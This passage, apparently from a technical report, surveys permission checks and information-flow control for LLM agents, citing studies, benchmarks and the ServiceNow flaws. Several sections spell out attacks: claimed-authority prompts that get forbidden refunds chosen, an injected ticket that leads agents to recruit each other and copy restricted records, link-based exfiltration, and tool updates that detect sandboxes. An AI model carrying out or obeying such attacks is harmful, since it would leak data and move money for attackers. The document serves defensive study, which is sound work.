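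In the seven steps, the software identifies the front end and the user from the session and takes only the operation from the model. An attacker with complete control of the model could therefore propose any operation but could not choose whose permissions the software checks it against.

The check at step 6 should use current data. An employee may open a conversation in the morning and lose the right to issue refunds at noon, while the conversation is still running. A check that looks up her roles at each call refuses her next refund, but one that relies on the morning's tool list or on a role stored in her token would allow it.

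### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

The system checks the matrix at steps 3 and 6. At step 3, a discovery-time check removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it. At step 6, a call-time check refuses any forbidden call the model proposes.

A model is much less likely to try to use a refund tool if its input doesn't describe one. Hiding tools also means that an attacker who asks the model to list them learns less, and it shortens the input, which matters when an organisation has hundreds of tools.

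Hiding a tool from the model does not enforce the permission, however, because the model can output any text, including the name of a tool missing from its list. An attacker can put the name in a message or a document, and a name like `issue_refund` is easy to guess. The name may also remain in the conversation from when the user had wider permissions. If the software runs every well-formed call it receives, it will run calls to hidden tools.

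A call-time check alone would be secure but awkward to use. The model would keep proposing calls that fail, and might tell a customer that a refund was on its way before the error came back. A system therefore needs the call-time check for security, and the discovery-time check makes the system work more smoothly by reducing the number of refused calls.

### A test with 507 tools

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well a model follows the matrix when the rules are only in its prompt. The test used 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how language models find and call tools. MCP has no built-in way to restrict tools by role.

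Uppala built a proxy, a program that sits between the model and the tools, to control which tools each role can use. Each tool has a label such as payments, analytics or identity, and a policy file lists which labels each role may use. The proxy reads the role from a signed token, returns only the permitted tools when the model's software requests a list, and checks the policy again when a tool call arrives.

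Uppala then wrote 200 adversarial tasks, each requesting something outside the assistant's role. Fifty named the forbidden operation, 50 implied it, 50 included a claim of special authority, and 50 began with a harmless request that prepared for the forbidden one. The model received between 71 and 182 tools at a time, under three conditions. In the first, it received the permitted and forbidden tools with no guidance. In the second, the system prompt also listed the permitted tools by name and prohibited the rest. In the third, the proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list.

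The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden | Claimed authority, no guidance | Claimed authority, allowlist in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% | 56% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% | 84% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% | 96% | 22% |

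Claims of authority were the most effective attack when the models had no guidance. In one task, a user tells an analytics assistant that he is the chief financial officer and asks it to override the access controls and process an urgent $5,000 refund. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose Stripe's refund tool. The allowlist reduced its failures against such claims from 96% to 22%.

The allowlist helped some models far more than others. Llama almost always followed it, but Qwen, a model of similar size, ignored it in more than a third of tasks. When a task only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen failed slightly more often with the allowlist (58%) than without it (52%). A business that relies on an allowlist would have to retest it with each new model.

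Uppala counted how often a model chose a forbidden tool from its list. In the third condition the list contained no forbidden tools, so the count had to be zero. The zeros in the table confirm that the filter removed the right tools, but they do not show whether the call-time check would withstand an attack, because these tasks did not test it.

Uppala found that models chose forbidden tools in 48–68% of cases without guidance and in 4–37% of cases when told which tools were forbidden. The abstract says the higher rates occurred even when models were told not to choose these tools, but according to the methods section, the models in that condition had not been told which tools were forbidden. In both conditions, Uppala forced the model to choose a tool, so it could not decline or ask a question.

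In a second experiment, Uppala let the models decide whether to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the allowlist in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of cases. These were not the adversarial requests, so the two results are not directly comparable, but Claude would probably have failed less often on the adversarial requests if it had been free to decline. Hiding the tools made a bigger difference to the other two models. Compared with the allowlist, it raised the share of cases with no call from 13% to 29% for Llama and from 35% to 86% for Qwen.

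The same experiment included 140 legitimate requests. Here hiding the forbidden tools had mixed effects:

| Model | All tools visible | Allowlist in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3% | 60.7% | 48.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

The proxy refused no permitted calls, so the differences come from how the models behaved when given a different list. Llama did better with a shorter list, while Qwen did worse. Uppala warns against treating the differences as a performance loss caused by the proxy itself.

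The proxy added little delay. Across 1,000 requests for a tool list, the median processing time was 1.5 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 4.4 milliseconds. Fetching the tools from a database took most of this time. The permission decision itself took a median of 0.002 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Uppala ran the proxy on a single machine without heavy traffic, and a busy service with its policy stored elsewhere would be slower.

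The study's only author tested one wording of the allowlist on three fairly small models. Larger and newer models would probably follow the allowlist more often. The proxy's protection also depends on nobody having stolen the token-signing key or planted malicious tool descriptions. It does not cover an assistant that passes work to another assistant with broader permissions.

### Testing a check on real tool calls

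Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a call-time check on calls that models produced. The study first appeared in August, and a second version, dated 20 October, withdraws several of the original's main claims.

The paper's first half examines self-arbitration, in which the model itself decides which of several conflicting instructions to follow. In the experiment, an assistant can delete files, and an attacker has put a record in its stored memory asking it to do so. The August version reported that GPT-4.1 mini recognised the record's authority as fabricated in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files anyway in 99.3%. The 98.7% figure was a scoring error, because Leong had searched the responses for words such as "fabricat", which also occur in sentences saying there is no sign of fabrication. When Leong repeated the experiment with two other models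 as judges, the two did not agree that any of the 150 responses treated the claim as false. In a broader test, ten models were asked to examine the record first, and they expressed doubt in only 25 of 509 deletions.

Claimed authority looks less important in the corrected results than in Uppala's tests. A casual request from a colleague, which gave a reason but claimed no authority, led each of the ten models to delete files in at least 71 of 150 trials. For six of them, it worked more often than the forged record. The system prompt in this test did not prohibit deletion, so the models broke no rule by complying. But a filter that looks for claims of authority would miss this request.

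Leong's results also show that a model's reliability is hard to express as a single number. Across 14,294 trials with 29 models, the average deletion rate was 1.21% counting only calls that named the protected folder, 12.9% when calls on a folder containing it were included, and 20.2% counting every deletion. Under the same name and test conditions, one deployment of GPT-4.1 made the forbidden call in 1 of 126 trials and another made it in 16 of 74.

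The second half of the study moves the decision from the model to software outside it, which makes two checks. Before records enter the model's input, the software discards any that lack a valid tag computed with a secret key. The second check covers tool calls. Before the model runs, the software may issue a capability, in this case a ticket that permits deletion within one folder. The software never shows the ticket to the model, and it compares the ticket's folder with the path in the model's proposed call.

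Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The deletions acted on real files, and Leong compared the files before and after each trial instead of relying on the check's log.

| Situation | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | The first check rejected all of them before any model ran |
| Validly signed record asks for a deletion, no ticket exists | 150 | The models made 123 attempts, none of which ran |
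| Validly signed record asks for a deletion outside the ticket's folder | 108 | The models made 83 attempts outside the folder, none of which ran |
| Validly signed record asks for a deletion inside the ticket's folder | 42 | Deletions ran in 31 trials |
| The owner has approved a deletion | 150 | Deletions ran in 120 trials |
| Ordinary request to list or archive files | 150 | The models called a tool in 146 trials |

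Most of the 30 failures among approved deletions came from a limit on the length of the models' output. With a higher limit, 144 of 150 succeeded. The 31 harmful deletions inside the folder are a more serious problem. The attacker asked for something the ticket permitted, so the check allowed the call, as designed.

Leong also found two flaws in the checks themselves. One was in the test that rejects records more than 300 seconds old. The software calculated a record's age by subtracting its timestamp from the current time, so a record dated 600 seconds in the future had an age of −600 and passed. Leong fixed this by rejecting records dated more than five seconds in the future. An attacker would have needed the signing key to exploit the flaw.

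The other flaw was in an earlier version of the file path test, which accepted any path whose text began with the name of the permitted folder. But a folder can contain a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to somewhere else on the disk. The models made 34 attempts to delete files through such a link, and the old test would have allowed all of them. The new test refused all 34 because it follows the link first and then checks where it leads.

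Both flaws were in code short enough to read in a few minutes, which is why Anderson's third requirement calls for testing as well as small size. The second flaw also shows that a permission check has to examine the same thing that the operation will act on. If an operation accepts two spellings of a customer number, for example, the check should convert both to one form before comparing them.

Leong's prototype fell short of complete mediation too. The tool for listing files passed whatever path the model supplied straight to the operating system. In three cases, Gemini generated a call to a code-execution tool that the check did not cover. The test environment had no such tool, so nothing ran, but in a real system with one, the call could have bypassed the check.

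Leong describes the experiment as a test of whether the code works correctly, and does not claim that it measures resistance to determined attackers. Only 33 of a further 473 attacks exercised the code, so that set is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Leong worked alone, nobody has replicated the results, and the second version comes without code or data.

### Why identity must come from the session

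Even a perfect permission check gives the wrong answer if it looks up the wrong user. Anderson's concept assumes that the system has positively identified every user at all times, and leaves how users are identified to other parts of the system.

A conversation cannot provide that identification. If a customer types that she is the finance director, the model has no independent way to verify this, and neither would a better model. The permission check should therefore ignore anything in the conversation about who the user is, including an email address, an employee number or a claim that a supervisor has approved the request.

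Developers can easily break this rule by accident. For example, a refund operation might take the requesting employee's name as an argument. The model would then fill in the name from the conversation, where an attacker could supply a manager's name. The software should take the name from the session instead and leave that argument out of the description given to the model. If an anonymous visitor needs access to an account, the chatbot can send her to the ordinary login page, so her password never enters the conversation.

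*Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025) proposes attaching signed permissions to each user message. Before running a call from the model, the server verifies the permissions and checks that they cover the call. The permissions can depend on recent events, such as whether the user has entered a password in the last five minutes. In one of Chan's examples, a user asks for a recipe from a website that contains a hidden instruction to email the user's password to an attacker. The server lets the model fetch the page, which needs only a low level of permission, but blocks the email.

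Chan acknowledges the drawback that the user's device has to determine the permissions. The signature shows that nobody has altered them since, but not that the device set them correctly. That may be acceptable for an assistant on someone's own phone, but an attacker using a public chatbot controls the device, so there the server should determine the permissions.

### Why the chatbot must not hold administrator credentials

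The check also has to be the only way to reach the operations. Suppose the program that runs the chatbot has an administrator's password for the database and checks the matrix before using it. An attacker who exploits a bug in that program can use the password without going through the check. The same is true if the chatbot has a tool that runs code on the same machine. By Anderson's reasoning, the whole program then becomes part of the security apparatus, which is far too large to test completely.

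A safer design splits the work between two programs. The first handles the conversation and runs the model. It can send proposed calls to the second, but has no credentials for the database or the payment system. The second program contains the permission check and holds those credentials. It is small, and it never interprets text from the conversation as instructions.

The retailer can also give each front end its own database account, limited to the operations in its row of the matrix. If a mistake like Leong's path test let a forbidden call through, the database would still reject it. With a shared administrator account, the database would accept the call, and its logs would not show which front end had made it.

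The signing key needs similar care, because whoever has it can create a token for any user. Leong's tags use a shared key, so any program that can verify a tag can also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this by using one key to sign and another to verify. The exposed program that runs the chatbot can then verify tokens but not create them.

### The ServiceNow flaw

A flaw in ServiceNow, a cloud platform that companies use to automate IT support and other internal work, let an attacker pass as an administrator through a chat interface. This was an authentication failure, not a prompt injection, because the attacker didn't have to trick a model into disobeying its instructions. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni reported the flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025.

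ServiceNow lets employees reach its chatbot from outside services such as Slack. In the affected set-up, the outside service had to present a secret, and the platform then matched the person writing to an employee's account. Costello found that ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer and that the platform matched people to accounts by email address, without requiring a password or second factor. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator.

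According to AppOmni, this would have done little harm on its own, because an attacker could have sent misleading messages to support staff but could not have seen their replies. AI agents made it much more serious. ServiceNow had included an example agent that could create records in any table, including the tables for users and their roles. Costello showed that an outsider could impersonate an administrator, start this agent and have it create a new account with full administrator rights.

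Other safeguards did not help. ServiceNow's separate interface for outside agents required an account, but the chat interface led to the same agents without one. Any active agent could run if the user had the right permissions, even in a channel where no one had deployed it, though people who knew the platform generally believed otherwise. Leaving an agent out of every channel hid it but did not block calls to it. The example agent also asked for confirmation before creating each record, but the attacker could confirm under the same false identity.

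A check on the front end could have stopped this attack. If the row for outside chat services had contained a 0 for creating user accounts, the call would have failed under any user's name. A check on the user's role would not have stopped it, because the attacker was impersonating an administrator, so *H* was 1 in the formula for effective permission.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and classifies it as execution with unnecessary privileges. In October 2025, within a week of Costello's report, ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the example agent on the systems it hosts. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported that nobody had yet seen attackers exploit the flaw, and a US government assessment dated 14 January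 2026 in the catalogue entry also lists no exploitation.

AppOmni calls the ServiceNow flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, though the firm sells a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents. The underlying mistakes were ordinary. Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents*, observes that a shared credential or a faulty link between accounts can let attackers act through a trusted agent. AppOmni advises ServiceNow's customers to require a second factor when the platform links an outside identity to an account, to review new agents before anyone can use them, and to switch off unneeded agents.

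## Which injected instructions does the matrix fail to stop?

A permission check that works perfectly still allows every call whose cell in the matrix contains a 1, regardless of which customer's order the call reads, where the text behind the call came from, or what the operation's code does. An attacker who has manipulated the model can therefore do harm with permitted calls, and some attacks don't need a harmful call.

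### The right operation on the wrong record

The 1 in the matrix that lets the public chatbot read orders applies to other people's orders as well as the customer's own. Someone who enters a stranger's order number and claims to be collecting the order for a neighbour may therefore get the stranger's address.

The matrix does not check object scope, which limits the records an operation may touch for a given user. In the work-order system for store chains, Pan and Hou apply this check after the matrix. Their scopes nest in four levels: tenant (a company that uses the system), brand, store and user. The search tool can query every ticket, but a store manager gets only his own store's tickets. The software blocks every operation across tenants, whatever the user's role. Pan and Hou keep the two layers separate because looking up a matrix cell is fast, while the software can apply scope accurately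 only when it queries the data.

Scope adds a factor to the earlier formula for effective permission. Let *S*(*u*, *x*) be 1 if record *x* lies within user *u*'s scope, and 0 otherwise:

*E*(*f*, *u*, *o*, *x*) = *M*(*f*, *o*) × *H*(*u*, *o*) × *S*(*u*, *x*)

The retailer can build this into the database query. The model supplies the order number, the session supplies the customer number, and the query returns an order only if both numbers match. The attacker who read 4,000 orders at $50 each in the earlier example could then read only his own.

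Scope helps much less in a staff member's session. A support employee's scope covers every customer she might have to help, so an injection that reaches her assistant can still make it read all their orders.

A model can also pick the wrong record without any attacker. Pan and Hou gave an agent 50 tasks through a conventional interface that required exact identifiers, and it used a wrong or invented identifier in 14 of them. When the tools accepted a description such as "downtown branch" and looked up the identifier, the number fell to two.

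### Harmful arguments

The scope check doesn't stop the man with the undamaged television, because the order is his own. The check in Leong's test had the same gap, allowing harmful deletions inside the permitted folder.

Rules on arguments narrow what a permitted call can do. For `issue_refund`, the retailer could require that the amount is no more than the customer paid, that the money goes back to the original card, and that the warehouse has recorded a return. The limits on amount and destination cap the loss. Only the return requirement would stop the television refund, because the customer cannot write to the warehouse record. If the rule relied on a "damaged" field that the back-office agent fills in from the ticket, the customer would control that field and the rule would not stop the refund.

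Rules can also cover how much a call changes. Pan and Hou's software raises a call's risk level when it affects more than ten records or cannot be undone, and holds high-risk calls until a person approves them. Over four weeks it handled 1,247 calls that changed data and escalated 23 of them unnecessarily. If the same call is repeated within 24 hours, the software returns the first result instead of running it again, so an attacker who got the model to repeat an identical refund ten times in that period would be paid once.

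Argument rules work badly when the argument is a program. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel warned that allow-lists made some injection attacks easier because the organisation had already approved the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, he said, an agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox that was supposed to contain the agent.

The article does not identify the attacks, but *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes how rules for shell commands can fail. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, compares the text of a command with a list of forbidden ones. In March 2026, a regression made it check only the first command in a chain, so a forbidden command could run if it followed a harmless one. An agent with permission to run Python can also open a forbidden file with a one-line program, which a rule about shell commands doesn't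 cover. The paper proposes rules about files instead of commands. A generated program can open a file only through an object that the software derived from a permitted folder, and the software follows symbolic links before it creates that object.

This is a reason for the retailer to give the chatbot `find_order`, which takes one order number, rather than a general `run_query` that accepts any SQL. A programmer can write a complete rule for an order number.

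### Data that leaves through permitted channels

An attacker can steal data through a chatbot's ordinary replies as well as by email. For example, an injection can make the chatbot add a link containing the customer's address to its answer. If she clicks the link, the attacker's server receives the address. A chat window that loads images automatically could send the same data without a click. EchoLeak also needed no action by the user, so training staff to avoid suspicious links is not enough.

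An agent is critically exposed if it can read private data, processes untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. The retailer's internal assistant gets all three from two cells of the matrix. The 1 for `find_order` lets it read customer records and the delivery notes that strangers write, and the 1 for `send_email` lets it communicate externally. Each permission looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who approves cells one at a time could miss the problem.

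Meta's "Rule of Two" is a design rule that allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session without human approval. An article in SC Media by an author at the security firm Sophos lists the properties as processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems and changing state externally. Changing state includes actions such as paying a refund, so the rule covers more than data theft.

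The retailer can test its matrix against the rule. It labels each column with the properties that operation brings, then, for each row, collects the labels of the columns marked 1. A short program can flag any row with all three properties. The program should use each front end's reach, because another component may supply a property missing from the front end's own row.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Fogel called both ideas helpful heuristics but not complete defences, and said research had already shown attacks succeeding with only two of the properties. The article does not identify that research, but such attacks are easy to construct. For example, an instruction injected into a stranger's ticket can make an agent pay a fraudulent refund, even if the agent reads no private data. Such an agent lacks one part of the trifecta, and it may also satisfy the Rule of Two, depending on whether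 the payment system counts as sensitive.

Limiting where the chatbot can send data addresses the leak more directly. The retailer could let `send_email` write only to the address on the customer's account, and strip links to outside sites from every reply. SC Media describes a general form called the sealed tool, in which a separate program holds the credentials, writes the web request and contacts only listed addresses. Hiding the password would be weaker on its own, because an agent that writes its own requests could send them, password included, to an attacker's server. The article reports finding no single project that offers sealed tools in full.

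He also thinks the threat is mostly theoretical so far, since the best-known examples are research demonstrations. But he cites a Google study of public web pages that found malicious injection attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

### Text stored for a stronger reader

A list of approved destinations fails if the attacker can read one of them. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, who also found the ServiceNow impersonation flaw, showed this on the same platform without impersonating anyone. *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (The Hacker News, November 2025) covered the work.

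ServiceNow's agents can recruit one another when one cannot finish a task alone. AppOmni found the default settings made this easy. The platform put agents published to the same chat channel into one team and marked them as discoverable, often without the customer realising.

Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One sorted support tickets into categories, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a low-privileged user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and proceeded as follows:

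1. The low-privileged user opened a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy in the contents of another, restricted ticket. If the agent could not do so, it was to find one that could.
2. The administrator asked the sorting agent to categorise the new ticket.
3. The sorting agent read the description and recruited the record agent.
4. The record agent read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the new one.
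5. The low-privileged user opened his own ticket and read them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where email was enabled, to send records outside the organization. The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the conversation, so every step passed the role check. The copied ticket required no email or web request because its owner already had permission to read it.

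ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni recommends putting agents with different jobs in separate teams, which limits what each agent can reach. It also recommends requiring a user to confirm each action by a powerful tool.

Under a stricter rule that David C endorsed, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it processes. The ticket's author could not read the restricted ticket, so an agent that had read his text could not read the restricted ticket either. *Language-Based Agent Control* implements this rule in a working system called ELBA, which records the sources of everything a model has read and checks each later operation against them.

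Stored text can also cause harm later. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains an attacker's instruction and bank account number. The instruction could change Tuesday's plan if the model reads the invoice again. The account number is dangerous even if the plan is correct, because the agent would send the payment to the attacker. A detector that looks for instructions would not flag the account number.

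In their system, SPA, the software stores Monday's results with labels for how trustworthy and confidential they are. On Tuesday the planning model receives only a description of what is stored. The software fetches the account number when the plan runs and checks its label before paying. Girrens and Wang tested this on tasks split over several requests. Attacks succeeded in 0.6% of runs when the planner also had the stored contents, and in 0.3% when it had only descriptions. They concede that their attacks rarely tried to exploit stored text, so the small difference is weak evidence of how well SPA resists an attacker who does.

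### A tool that changes after approval

Each column of the matrix names an operation, which an administrator approves based on what its code does at the time. Suppose the retailer uses an outside company's tool to format addresses. If the company, or someone who has taken over its account, releases a new version that also copies customer records, the operation's name and its cell in the matrix stay the same.

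In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven agent programs, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They wrote a harmless tool that cleans up text, had a scanner approve it, then replaced it with a version that still cleaned up text but also sent a fake password file to another server, placed an order or overwrote a research note, depending on the test. The tool's name, description and inputs did not change.

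In the main experiment, the hidden action succeeded in all 2,100 tasks, and the agent still returned the correct cleaned text in 99.6% of them. Across all the experiments, including those with other models and tools, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time. The harmful code runs inside the tool and the model receives no malicious text, so this is not strictly a prompt injection. Instructions placed in the tool's updated description, which required the model to make a second call, succeeded 20.2% of the time. User approval of each call made no difference, because it covered the call and not the code.

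Timing also mattered, because the scanner blocked the harmful version in every round when Kan and colleagues submitted it for the first review. They had added that review as an experimental control, so the result does not show that the agent programs include such a review.

Reviewing every update was difficult. A language model acting as code reviewer rejected 98.3% of the harmful updates when the code was readable, but only 6.7% after a commercial tool had scrambled it. When old and new files were compared by similarity, a threshold strict enough to block all three harmful updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones. Running each update in a sandbox and recording its actions caught all 30 harmful runs without a false alarm, even with scrambled code. However, a variant that detected the sandbox ran harmlessly there and attacked afterwards.

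Kan and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to the exact code that somebody examined. The software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code and everything it depends on, and if the hash changes, the approval is cancelled. Because a hash does not show what the code does, they would also block each tool, while it runs, from file or network access outside its declared job. If the retailer ran the address tool with no network access and no database account, a malicious update could corrupt addresses but could not fetch or send the customer table.

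The attacker in this study must control a tool that the victim already trusts. That is difficult, but it has happened with ordinary software. Kan and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a Linux compression library whose maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a back door.

### Answers that need no operation

Suppose a seller on the retailer's website writes in a product description that the guarantee lasts ten years, or gives a false number for customer support and tells any assistant reading the page to recommend it. The chatbot looks up the product, which the matrix permits, and passes the claim or the number on to the customer. A customer who rings the number could give her card details to a criminal. Setting cells in the matrix to 0 would prevent this only if the chatbot lost access to product pages.

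Girrens and Wang treat the user's screen as a destination with its own policy. Before SPA displays an answer, it checks the label on each item, replaces any that fail with a redaction marker and shows the rest. This check depends on where a statement came from, not whether it is true. A loose policy would therefore let the false telephone number through, and one strict enough to block it would also hide honest product descriptions.

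The software can fill in important facts itself instead of letting the model write them. *Language-Based Agent Control* tested this with citations in 100 research tasks. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. In ELBA, a citation could be built only from a search result, and none of the 925 citations had these errors. The experiment measured accidental errors, not attacks, but the retailer could use the same design to insert guarantee periods and telephone numbers from its own tables. An attacker could still influence the free text around them.

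### Following data from its source to an operation

Several of these failures happen because the matrix records which operations a front end may run, but not where the instructions and arguments came from. Information-flow control tracks their origin by attaching labels to data and checking the labels whenever the data is about to go somewhere.

The best-known design for language models is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it grew out of his "dual LLM" proposal, in which a privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

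Suppose an employee asks the retailer's assistant to email a summary of the open orders to Dana, her manager. One of the orders has an attacker's instruction in its delivery notes.

**The plan.** The privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but no orders. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
orders = find_order(status="open")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these orders", orders)
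send_email(to="Dana", body=summary)
```

The plan is complete before anyone reads a delivery note, so an instruction in a note cannot add a step.

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It passes the orders to the quarantined model and stores the output in the variable `summary`. The privileged model does not receive the contents of either variable.

**The labels.** The interpreter records the source of each value and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. If *t*(*x*) is 1 when *x* comes only from trusted sources, and *r*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then a value *z* computed from *x* and *y* has:

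*t*(*z*) = *t*(*x*) × *t*(*y*)

*r*(*z*) = *r*(*x*) ∩ *r*(*y*)

The summary is therefore untrusted, and only staff may read it.

Before each operation runs, the interpreter checks the labels on its arguments against a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes two such policies. One permits an action only if the decision to take it was made in a trusted context. The other permits data to leave only if every recipient may read it. The email goes out because Dana's name came from the employee's request and Dana is on the staff.

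The labels are needed because an attacker can influence the arguments passed to a plan's steps even when the steps themselves are fixed. Suppose the employee had asked the assistant to send an order to "the address in the delivery notes". The plan would rightly include a step to extract the address, and the attacker could influence which address the quarantined model returned. Willison credits the CaMeL paper with finding this flaw in his proposal. In CaMeL, the address inherits the notes' untrusted label, so the interpreter can refuse to send the email or ask the employee to approve it.

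A permission matrix would allow every email here, since the assistant has a 1 for sending email regardless of the recipient. CaMeL can allow a message to Dana and block one to the attacker within the same session.

Conditions in a plan can also let untrusted data control which steps run. If a program refunds an order whenever a carrier's email says the parcel is lost, the email determines whether the refund runs, even though the amount and order number come from the retailer's records. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and does not count it as a breach of the plan, because the planner wrote both branches in advance. SPA is stricter. It makes every step inside a condition inherit the label of the data that the condition tests, so it would reject the refund if the payment tool required trusted input.

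Other systems use labels differently. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues present Fides, a planner that tracks both confidentiality and trustworthiness. In ELBA, the model reading untrusted text may keep its tools, but the software checks each tool call against what that model has read.

### What information-flow control costs

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel environments while attackers plant instructions in the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided its tools among several agents and tried 949 attacks on each of five models. With CaMeL, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

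The strongest models leave little for a defence to improve on this benchmark. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, and the four models in *Language-Based Agent Control* resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack environment without any policy. The paper therefore simulated the worst case by giving the model the attacker's text as its instructions. Without policies, up to 42% of these injections succeeded, depending on the model. With ELBA's policies, none of 735 injections succeeded on any model.

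The price is unfinished work. The table gives the tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| System | Tasks | Flow policies off | Flow policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 21 Slack tasks, four models | 13 to 17 | 4 to 6 |
| ELBA | 21 Slack tasks, four models | 14 to 18 | 8 to 10 |
| SPA | 97 AgentDojo tasks, GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% | 29.0% |

Twenty-one tasks is a small sample, but all three systems completed far fewer of them with the policies on. Girrens and Wang found that most of SPA's loss came from plans that passed outside data to a protected action. Many legitimate requests do this, such as a request to pay the bill in an attached file. They suggest labelling individual fields, or raising a value's trust level after an explicit check. The retailer, for example, could check whether the account number on an invoice matches the supplier's record.

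Fixing the plan in advance also reduces the number of tasks completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without flow policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and the share of completed tasks still fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing it, which stronger models do better. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

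CaMeL is also so slow that a customer waiting in a chat window would probably leave. In tests under attack, *AttriGuard* (2026) measured an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, up from 11 seconds without a defence.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and if the software asks for approval too often, users may start agreeing to everything. Willison notes that the CaMeL paper admits both problems. According to SC Media, no mainstream agent program had adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern when its article appeared.

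### Where the labels stop

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent pasted that agent's summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a request from its user and added the email to its plan.

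Each agent had followed its own rules, but the labels were lost in the messages between them. The researchers' remedy splits every message in two. The receiving planner gets an instruction, which may not contain anything derived from a tool's output, and the data is sent separately with its labels. With this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but the share of completed AssetOpsBench tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The retailer's chatbot and back-office agent would need the same split, because a ticket mixes the customer's words with a request for action.

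A more basic difficulty is that the user of a public chatbot may be the attacker. Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude attacks typed by the user, and CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so when the man with the undamaged television asks for a refund, the planner may write a plan that pays him. The warehouse record and the limit on the amount have to stop that plan. SPA's labels would not catch the malicious update to the address tool either, because Girrens and Wang assume that each tool's name still refers to the implementation the organisation intended.

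## How much do permission checks reduce successful attacks in tests?

In most published tests, permission checks outside the model cut the attack success rate from 25–50% to below 10%, and sometimes to zero. However, these checks use finer rules than the retailer's permission matrix, and most of the attacks came from fixed sets that nobody had adapted to get around the checks.

### How AgentDojo scores an attack

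Most of the figures come from AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments, each with data such as emails or transactions, tools that read or change the data, and places for an attacker's text.

A test case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, which make 144 pairs. The four environments together have 629 pairs.

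For each pair, the software puts the attacker's text in data that the agent will read while doing the user's task. When the agent finishes, ordinary code compares the environment before and after the run. One function checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent could also fool the judge.

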